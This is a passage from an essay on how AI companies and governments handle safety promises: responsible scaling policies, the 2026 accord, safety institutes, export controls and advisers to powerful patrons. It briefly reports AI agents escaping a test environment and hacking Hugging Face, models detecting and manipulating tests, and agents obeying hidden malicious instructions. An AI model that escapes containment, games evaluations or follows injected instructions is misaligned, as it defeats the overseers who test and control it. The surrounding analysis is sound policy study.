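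OpenAI adopted some of what Sutskever and Leike wanted. The team published research on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, and the company offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. But if the reports are right, OpenAI didn't provide most of the promised computing power, which the four-year plan needed to be credible. Its leaders may have meant to keep the promise and then found that ChatGPT's customers needed the same chips. The vague wording made the promise easier to abandon, because nobody had agreed how much computing power the team should have received by any given date.

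### Responsible scaling policies

In a responsible scaling policy, a company publishes the safeguards it must have before it develops or releases more capable models. ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Each developer would name the abilities its safeguards could not yet handle, test for them, and pause if its models acquired them before the safeguards were ready. The developer would also give outsiders ways to check its compliance.

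For example, a developer might find that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent misuse before letting anyone, including its own staff, use the model. If it could not protect the model from theft, it would have to stop developing other models with the same ability until its security improved.

METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. In October 2023, after some readers worried that its proposal seemed to offer them in place of laws, METR revised it to make clear that they were not a substitute. METR also foresaw that careful companies might pause while reckless ones carried on, so the proposal let a developer continue if it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, board and government that its work was no longer safe.

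Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published the general proposal, and thanked the group for its advice. In that first version, Anthropic (2023) defined safety levels modelled loosely on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities advanced faster than the required safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

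Anthropic was stricter than METR about competitors. It could imagine loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It also said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to create one, a comparison that would later become important.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the promised safety margin. Anthropic thought these lapses posed little risk. The 2024 version of the policy allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three, but kept the promise to pause training and, as a last resort, to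 delete a model.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for the first time and narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic now excluded other sophisticated insiders too.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

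| Question | METR's proposal, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must the company pause or delay? | When dangerous abilities outrun safeguards | The same | When it has a significant lead and cannot show that the risk is contained, or when all close rivals can show this and it has not matched them |
| What if rivals are less careful? | It may continue as a last resort, if it admits that its work is unsafe | It may loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | It follows its own plan and recommends stricter rules for the whole industry |
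| Do rivals' risks count? | Yes, if they are unacceptably high | No | Yes, but it must explain the comparison, and its board and trustees must approve |

The trustees belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, tests had not produced the clear warnings it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, some of the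 safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had reported that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Firstpost quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" as well as the lack of regulation. These reasons are serious, because a pause by one company could leave the public no safer, and a company may just interpret a rule loosely if nobody can satisfy it.

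METR had already described the problem of competition in 2023, and Anthropic had chosen the stricter wording anyway. The company also conceded that no careful developer had yet had to pause while others went ahead. It changed the rule in 2026, as the old one came closer to taking effect. Two weeks earlier, it had decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure.

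In some ways version 3.0 is closer to METR's proposal than the original policy was. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with risky work by comparing itself with rivals, it has to say so and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. But under METR's proposal a company would have to openly invoke an exception to continue, while Anthropic now requires a pause only in exceptional cases.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders think the company broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it published the change and its reasons. Still, people who relied on the promise to pause had reason to feel misled, since such a promise matters most when it is hard to keep.

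Anthropic has since softened the change slightly, but it has not restored the general obligation. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and later that month it gave the trustees power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in July 2026, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, to make its models safer.

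Other developers adopted similar policies soon after Anthropic's first version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits these policies with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI made an allowance for rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and kept its own protections stronger.

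### Outside ethics boards

Companies have also sought advice from outside panels. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google abolished the council nine days after announcing it.

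The council never met, so nobody can tell whether Google would have taken its advice. Google wanted a range of political views, while many of its employees thought choosing James gave her positions undeserved respect. Their dispute was about whose reputation Google should draw on or enhance, and it took place before the council had given any advice.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, influenced the company for several years. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced plans to develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Smith paused the project.

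The board could respect Smith's aim, and he had never promised to obey the board. But he announced the plan without giving the members time to consider this much larger use, and they did not want their names attached to it. Their resignation was public, nearly united and easy to understand, which probably explains why it worked better than most resignations. But it affected only the drones. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon cameras with facial recognition.

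### Rules on paper

John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organisation might adopt a rule and then not follow it. Organisations need the approval of governments, professions and the public, so they create the offices and procedures that outsiders expect. When some of these get in the way of daily work, an organisation can keep the approval by decoupling its rules from its practice, which means adopting a rule on paper while staff carry on as before. Managers can do this without lying, by keeping goals vague, avoiding close inspection and assuming that everyone acts in good faith.

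The Superalignment pledge has several of these features, because OpenAI never explained how to measure the 20% and no outsider could inspect its use. By contrast, Anthropic considered defining its next safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose. It changed the written rule instead, which at least let people see what it had dropped.

Anthropic also says its policy pushed it to build classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the chatbot's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. In a 2025 paper on an early version, its researchers reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's restrictions from 86% to 4.4%. They refused only slightly more harmless requests but needed about 24% more computing power. The company made these measurements itself, using artificial attacks,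 and it might have built some protection anyway to avoid scandal or lawsuits. Still, it took on a real expense, which would be hard to explain if the policy had been only for show.

This fits the condition *f* > *c* from the simple model of promises, in which a patron keeps a safeguard only if breaking the promise would cost more than keeping it. Anthropic kept its third level of safeguards, whose cost it describes as reasonable. It dropped its general promise to pause when it expected that promise to become much more costly to keep.

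Public statements are poor evidence of whether a company follows its rules. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied 424 articles on OpenAI's website from 2015 to mid-2025. Only 16 used the word "ethics" or a related form, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. OpenAI labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. Wilfley and colleagues connect this to "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to protect a company's reputation. Their counts show which problems OpenAI preferred to discuss, but a company that writes often about safety may also be working on it.

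### Safety scores that rise with capability

Even when a company does the work it describes as safety research, the results may mostly reflect general improvements in its models. Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them statistically into one capability score for each model. This score captured about three-quarters of the variation between models. They then measured how closely it tracked the models' scores on tests researchers used to measure safety.

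The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on the safety test as on capability. A company could therefore train a larger model in the usual way and present its higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing".

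On WMDP, by contrast, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were less safe, with a correlation of almost −0.9. More capable models also behaved no better on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which players can gain by deceiving or harming others. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how closely a new safety test tracks capability, and concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve by itself. Guest and colleagues gave public funders similar advice.

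A safety property with a high correlation can still be valuable, because a more truthful model is better for its users whether the improvement came from safety research or from more training data. But a high correlation weakens a company's claim to deserve credit for special effort. The correlations also describe models from 2024 and earlier, and could change as companies train their models differently.

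Since then, companies have found it harder to draw conclusions from test scores. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic warned that models might increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It now writes an argument about how dangerous its models are and what it has done to reduce the risk, instead of relying on fixed scores. The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the argument is good enough. The policy requires an outside review only when the trustees ask for one, or when a report covers models that could greatly accelerate research and the company has removed important information from the public version.

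## AI safety proposals in the hands of governments

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, arguing that one company could achieve little alone and that governments had been slow to act. Five months later, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help with this problem. In September, the president and six companies signed a one-page list of voluntary promises that did not mention the problem.

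### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reported on the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. Its signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said that society might need more time, but that no company or country could slow down alone without falling too far behind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace deliberately.

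They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not name the tools. An agreement to slow down would presumably need a way for each country to check that the others were not secretly training more powerful models.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the letter and counts its signers, who were about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Altman then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

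Mowshowitz thought the cautious wording was wise because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either ordinary security problems or human extinction. Fortune (2026) suggested that the signers were also being careful with a government that had recently restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The wording made it hard to say afterwards whether the government had done what the signers asked.

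Amodei was more specific in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but neither company could take the other two steps alone.

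### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen technology executives. Six of them, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

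| | Employees' letter, July | Amodei's essay, September | Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Prepare the means to control it | Companies coordinate on it | Nothing |
| Outside checks | Nothing specific | Evaluators inside the companies | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Other countries | An international effort | Global cooperation | Nothing |
| Inside each company | Nothing | Admit the evaluators | Controls, a team to check them and a board committee |

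Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text, which describes four layers of controls and audits. In the first, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. It focuses particularly on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure its models do not hack into other systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures the company fixes any problems.

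The accord does not name an auditor or explain what would make one independent. It sets no deadline or penalty. Suppose an auditor finds, a week before release, that a new model can escape its test environment. The board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem, but the company does not have to delay the release or tell the government or the public. National Law Review points out that the company would also have chosen and paid the auditor.

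The accord's wording is weak too. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States points out that the companies only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. He wrote that government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded this way. He found "will" only in the promise to meet regularly and set standards. But the accord ends by declaring that the signatories "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, which is closer to a promise than he acknowledges.

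### The administration's reasons

Trump had been open about his aims. On the morning of the lunch, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and argued that the United States was well ahead. After the lunch, he said that the companies would regulate themselves and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

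Trump also had some democratic mandate for this position. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, and he revoked it on his first day back in office. But voters may have changed their minds since. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a poll in which more than seven in ten respondents preferred candidates who wanted stricter limits on AI.

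Eastland also found a real change in the administration's position. Officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. By signing the accord, Trump endorsed one of the things Amodei and others had been asking for. Four days earlier, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the administration had also acted on the letter's subject by announcing a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Tools for controlling the pace of development would go much further, but they would probably need a channel of this kind.

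A common defence of voluntary standards is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. An article in *National Law Review* accepts that a law listing every safeguard could soon be obsolete, but argues that a requirement for effective controls and independent tests would last longer. The speed of change is a good reason to keep a rule general, but a government could still make a general rule compulsory. The article suggests that Congress might do so and let regulators decide who qualifies as an auditor.

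The accord may have some legal force as a public promise. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it against companies that broke their published privacy policies. In 2012, Facebook settled such charges by accepting an order on how it handled users' data, and in 2019 the commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on it for breaking that order. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face a similar case. But the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first such deception, and a company that hired a weak auditor would probably have kept its promise.

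### From September to December

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, instead said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). By signing, Amodei had secured a public endorsement of outside evaluation, and the administration could show that its best-known critic in the industry had agreed to self-regulation.

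On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force was to consult companies, consumers and religious groups, among others, and report within 120 days. It first met at the end of October. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), one of its tasks was to consider whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing.

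The force met the signatories on 3 December and supplied some of the missing dates. According to a White House statement reported by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they planned to put their internal controls into practice, all by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

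These dates let outsiders check whether each company has hired an auditor, which they could not do in September. They still cannot check how thorough the audit is, because the companies have not agreed to publish the results. The December agreement casts doubt on the claim by AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large companies, that every signatory already had all four layers. If they all had external auditors, they would not have needed another month to hire them. Anthropic's policy, as of July, required an outside review only in limited circumstances.

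The accord therefore adopts only part of Amodei's proposal. The government accepted a weaker form of outside evaluation and left out the steps that would have constrained the race between companies. It did not adopt the employees' request, though the dialogue with China may produce some of what they asked for. Outside evaluation does not remove a company's fear that a rival will overtake it while it fixes the failing controls an auditor has found.

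An earlier agreement shows how voluntary promises can help lead to rules. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, which was already preparing an executive order (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*). The order, issued in October, required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government when training them and to share the results of their safety tests (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*). But Trump could cancel the order with a signature. His own accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law.

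### The renamed safety institutes

Governments have also built their own capacity to test AI. Researchers had argued that officials should not have to rely on companies' accounts of their models. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Both governments later dropped the word "safety" from the institutes' names.

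The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, so critics suspected the government was trying to please Washington. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, objected that bias was no longer part of the AI Security Institute's remit.

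| | Stated purpose before | Stated purpose after |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | Study misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control over AI | Study the most serious risks, especially to national security and from crime; leave out bias |
| American institute | Develop the science and practice of AI safety, covering national security, public safety and individual rights | Set voluntary standards with industry, test for risks to national security, assess foreign AI and resist burdensome rules abroad |

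The British institute's publications mostly support Kyle. Before the change, it had released software for testing models and measured how easily users could get around their safeguards. In the months after it, the institute published tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers, and launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It also helped run a study of political persuasion by chatbots, with almost 77,000 participants. All of this goes beyond a narrow idea of security. The clearest loss was work on bias, which had never been the institute's main subject.

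The American institute changed more. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the government had told its outside research partners to remove "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their goals and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

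That September, the renamed centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American agents it tested to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. It also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The finding about hidden instructions is useful to anyone who might use such an agent, regardless of Lutnick's aims. But the choice of subject shows a new aim, since the old institute's best-known tests examined American models before their release.

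The centre continued to test American models. OpenAI reported the same month that government testers had found a way to take over its ChatGPT agent, and that the company had fixed the flaws within one business day. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still included cooperation with the centre among the building blocks of a future safety system. Part of the American centre's work can therefore fairly be described as repurposed, while in Britain the government mostly changed the name and the emphasis.

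The new names may have protected the work. An administration that distrusted AI safety could have closed the American institute, but it had reason to keep one that tested models for weapons risks and assessed Chinese models. The names also weakened the case for studying harms that do not threaten national security. Other governments had also changed their language by early 2026. MeriTalk contrasts the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on safety with the declaration from a later summit in New Delhi, which stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

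### Export controls on AI chips

Training advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips. American companies design most of them, and making them requires machines from a few countries allied to the United States. In a 2020 paper, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed that these countries refuse to sell China the machines, so that it would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies. The democracies could then block sales for particular harmful uses. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also recommended limits on the machines, to keep China at least two generations behind in making chips.

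Some advocates of AI safety had a further reason to want American companies ahead. They thought a company with a large enough lead could give up part of it to delay a dangerous model without losing to a Chinese rival.

The Biden administration wanted the lead for its own sake. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The following month the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chipmaking machines and the most powerful chips, citing military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. The rules did not require American companies to use their lead to be more careful, so they could also use it to move faster.

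The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then slowed the connections on its A100 chip and sold the slower version to China as the A800. In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on data exchange speed. Its measure of performance multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation.

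| Nvidia chip | Performance | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted, then by licence under a rule of January 2026 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the new limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 but relented in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the government's measure, to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. A rule issued the next month set conditions, including independent testing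 of the chips in the United States and a cap on the number sold to China relative to American sales.

The administration's strategic argument, made by Huang and Sacks, was that restrictions would push China to develop its own chips, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged their companies from buying the H20, which weakened this argument because it suggested that China wanted to become independent either way.

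The evidence on the controls' effect is mixed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip restrictions were a bigger problem for his company than money. Yet DeepSeek built a strong model with the weakened chips Nvidia had sold legally before October 2023. Smuggling helped other companies. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

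Each administration kept the proposed method, controlling sales. Khan and Flynn had wanted to use it against particular harmful uses, Biden's officials used it to hold China back, and Trump's also used it to bargain and raise money. In 2026 the government applied these controls to American developers. According to *Fortune*, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after deciding that it had similar capabilities. The government could therefore slow a company down when it wanted to, so the September accord seems to have been voluntary by choice, not because the government lacked power.

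### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also make the opposite charge, that AI companies use safety advice to control the government. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out.

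If a compulsory AI audit cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. The large company might benefit if the rule drove the small one out of business.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, has warned companies not to use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would create an anticompetitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. *AI Central* applies this argument to the accord, whose signatories could later ask Congress to make their own practices compulsory for everyone. In August, the White House had already discussed rules for advanced models with the largest companies but did not publish them, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller companies were unhappy.

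Ferguson did not conclude that the large companies should be left alone. His agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and he became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. He and Trump both said they would strictly enforce existing laws.

The companies reply that the rules they support would apply mainly to themselves. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that licences should apply only to the most capable models, to avoid burdening small companies. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that a California safety law it had supported exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. This is a good answer for that law, though a company can support an exemption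 now and let it lapse later. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 also focused on the most capable systems. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's plan to write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

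| Channel | Meaning | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar direct pressure | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people | 7 |
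| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

Seventeen expert interviews cannot measure how much influence companies have, or show that any channel the experts mentioned changed a law. Still, the experts worried mainly that companies would escape strict rules altogether, whereas Ferguson worries that companies will get rules strict enough to hurt their rivals.

The companies disagree with one another. In 2025 Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who later signed the accord, helped fund a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, while Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger. *AI Central* therefore exaggerates in claiming that the accord asked for less than any signatory had publicly demanded. The accord needed all six signatures,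 so it could only be as strict as the most reluctant signatory would accept, and the president did not want a stricter one.

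## Whether to advise a patron with different aims

Amodei signed an accord much weaker than his own proposals and called it a start. People have long disagreed about whether an adviser should accept such bargains, and Thomas More argued both sides in *Utopia* (1516).

### Hythloday's refusal

In The Open Utopia's *Book I of Utopia*, a character named after More urges Raphael Hythloday, a well-travelled philosopher, to enter a king's service. Hythloday refuses, expecting that the king's ministers would not listen to him. He imagines sitting on the French king's council while ministers plot to keep Milan, recover Naples and add Flanders to the kingdom. He would tell the king to stay at home, because France is already too large for one man to govern well. If other ministers wanted to raise money by pretending to prepare for war, or by reviving forgotten laws and collecting the fines, he would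 propose limiting the royal treasury to a thousand pounds of gold.

The character More agrees, but blames Hythloday's approach. He says an adviser should suit his words to the occasion and work indirectly, so that if he cannot make things go well, they may be "as little ill as possible". He compares an adviser who gives up to a sailor who abandons ship in a storm because he cannot control the wind.

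Hythloday replies that a court will not let an adviser stay quiet. He has to approve the worst plans openly, and if he praises them faintly, people will take him for a spy or a traitor. Bad colleagues are more likely to corrupt him than he is to improve them. Even if he stays honest, he will share the blame for what they do.

Hythloday's claim about silence is too strong, since George Ball argued against escalation in Vietnam for years without having to praise it. Hythloday's own experience also counts against him. At Cardinal Morton's dinner table, he proposed that England put thieves to work instead of hanging them. A lawyer said this would endanger the nation, and the other guests agreed. Then the cardinal suggested that the king could test the idea by delaying a thief's execution, and do the same with vagabonds. Everyone now praised the plan, especially the part about vagabonds, which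 the cardinal had added. Hythloday tells the story to show how courtiers fawn, but it also shows a powerful man taking Hythloday's proposal seriously.

More himself joined Henry VIII's council soon after the book appeared and later became lord chancellor. He resigned in 1532, and the king had him executed in 1535 for refusing to accept royal supremacy over the English Church.

### Plato's doctor and Machiavelli's prince

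Hythloday mentions Plato's failure to reform Dionysius II, the young ruler of Syracuse. The fullest account is the Seventh Letter in *Plato's Letters*, where Plato explains that his friend Dion begged him to come. Plato doubted that a young man's interest in philosophy would last, but thought he could achieve everything if he persuaded this one person. He was also ashamed of seeming to be a man of words who never acted.

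In about the fourth month Dionysius accused Dion of plotting and exiled him. He lodged Plato in the citadel, where no ship's captain would take him away without orders, and word spread that Dionysius was very fond of him. Dionysius wanted Plato to praise him more highly than Dion but avoided studying philosophy, so he seems to have valued Plato's approval more than his advice.

The letter compares an adviser to a doctor. If a patient's way of life is making him ill, the doctor should first tell him to change it, and should stop advising him if he refuses. An adviser should likewise leave rulers who forbid him to question their regime and only want help in satisfying their desires. An adviser can therefore test a patron by raising the most important change first and seeing how the patron responds. But a patient who ignores his doctor mostly harms himself, whereas a bad ruler harms his subjects,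 who might still benefit from small improvements. Plato himself went back when Dionysius sent for him again.

Scholars dispute whether Plato wrote the letter. Myles Burnyeat and Michael Frede argued that its author lived too far from Plato's time to be a reliable witness, and *The Seventh Letter*, a discussion in *Oxford Studies in Ancient Philosophy*, supports them. Charles Kahn, reviewing *The Pseudo-Platonic Seventh Letter* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds Burnyeat's case unconvincing. He doubts that anyone but Plato would have wanted to report Plato's early sympathy with the oligarchs who ruled Athens. If Burnyeat and Frede are right, the letter is weak evidence about Syracuse, but its argument about the doctor is unaffected.

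In *The Prince*, Machiavelli advises the patron to choose a few wise men, let them speak freely on whatever he asks about, and then decide alone. A prince who lacks judgment cannot do this, because each counsellor has his own interests and the prince will not see through them. If he relies on one very able man instead, that man will soon take his state. Machiavelli concludes that good advice depends on the prince's prudence and does not produce it.

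On this view, an adviser should worry more about his choice of patron than about his arguments. But advice can sometimes improve a patron's judgment. The Brazilian mayors in Hjort and colleagues' experiments changed their beliefs when they saw new evidence, though that evidence was about better ways to do things they already wanted to do.

### George and the keener chemist

In the simple disclosure game, an adviser had more reason to speak when a rival was likely to supply the same idea. The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether this kind of reasoning captures everything that matters. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism", he describes George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research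 more eagerly.

Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, would tell George to accept because his family needs the money and he would slow the research down. Williams objects that this makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself. People build their lives around certain commitments, and George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of his. If he has to drop it whenever other people's plans change the calculation, he becomes only "a channel" between their plans and the best outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

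Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) points out that Williams criticised how utilitarians reason about such cases. He did not think their answers were always wrong. In a second case, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should, but denied that this was obvious.

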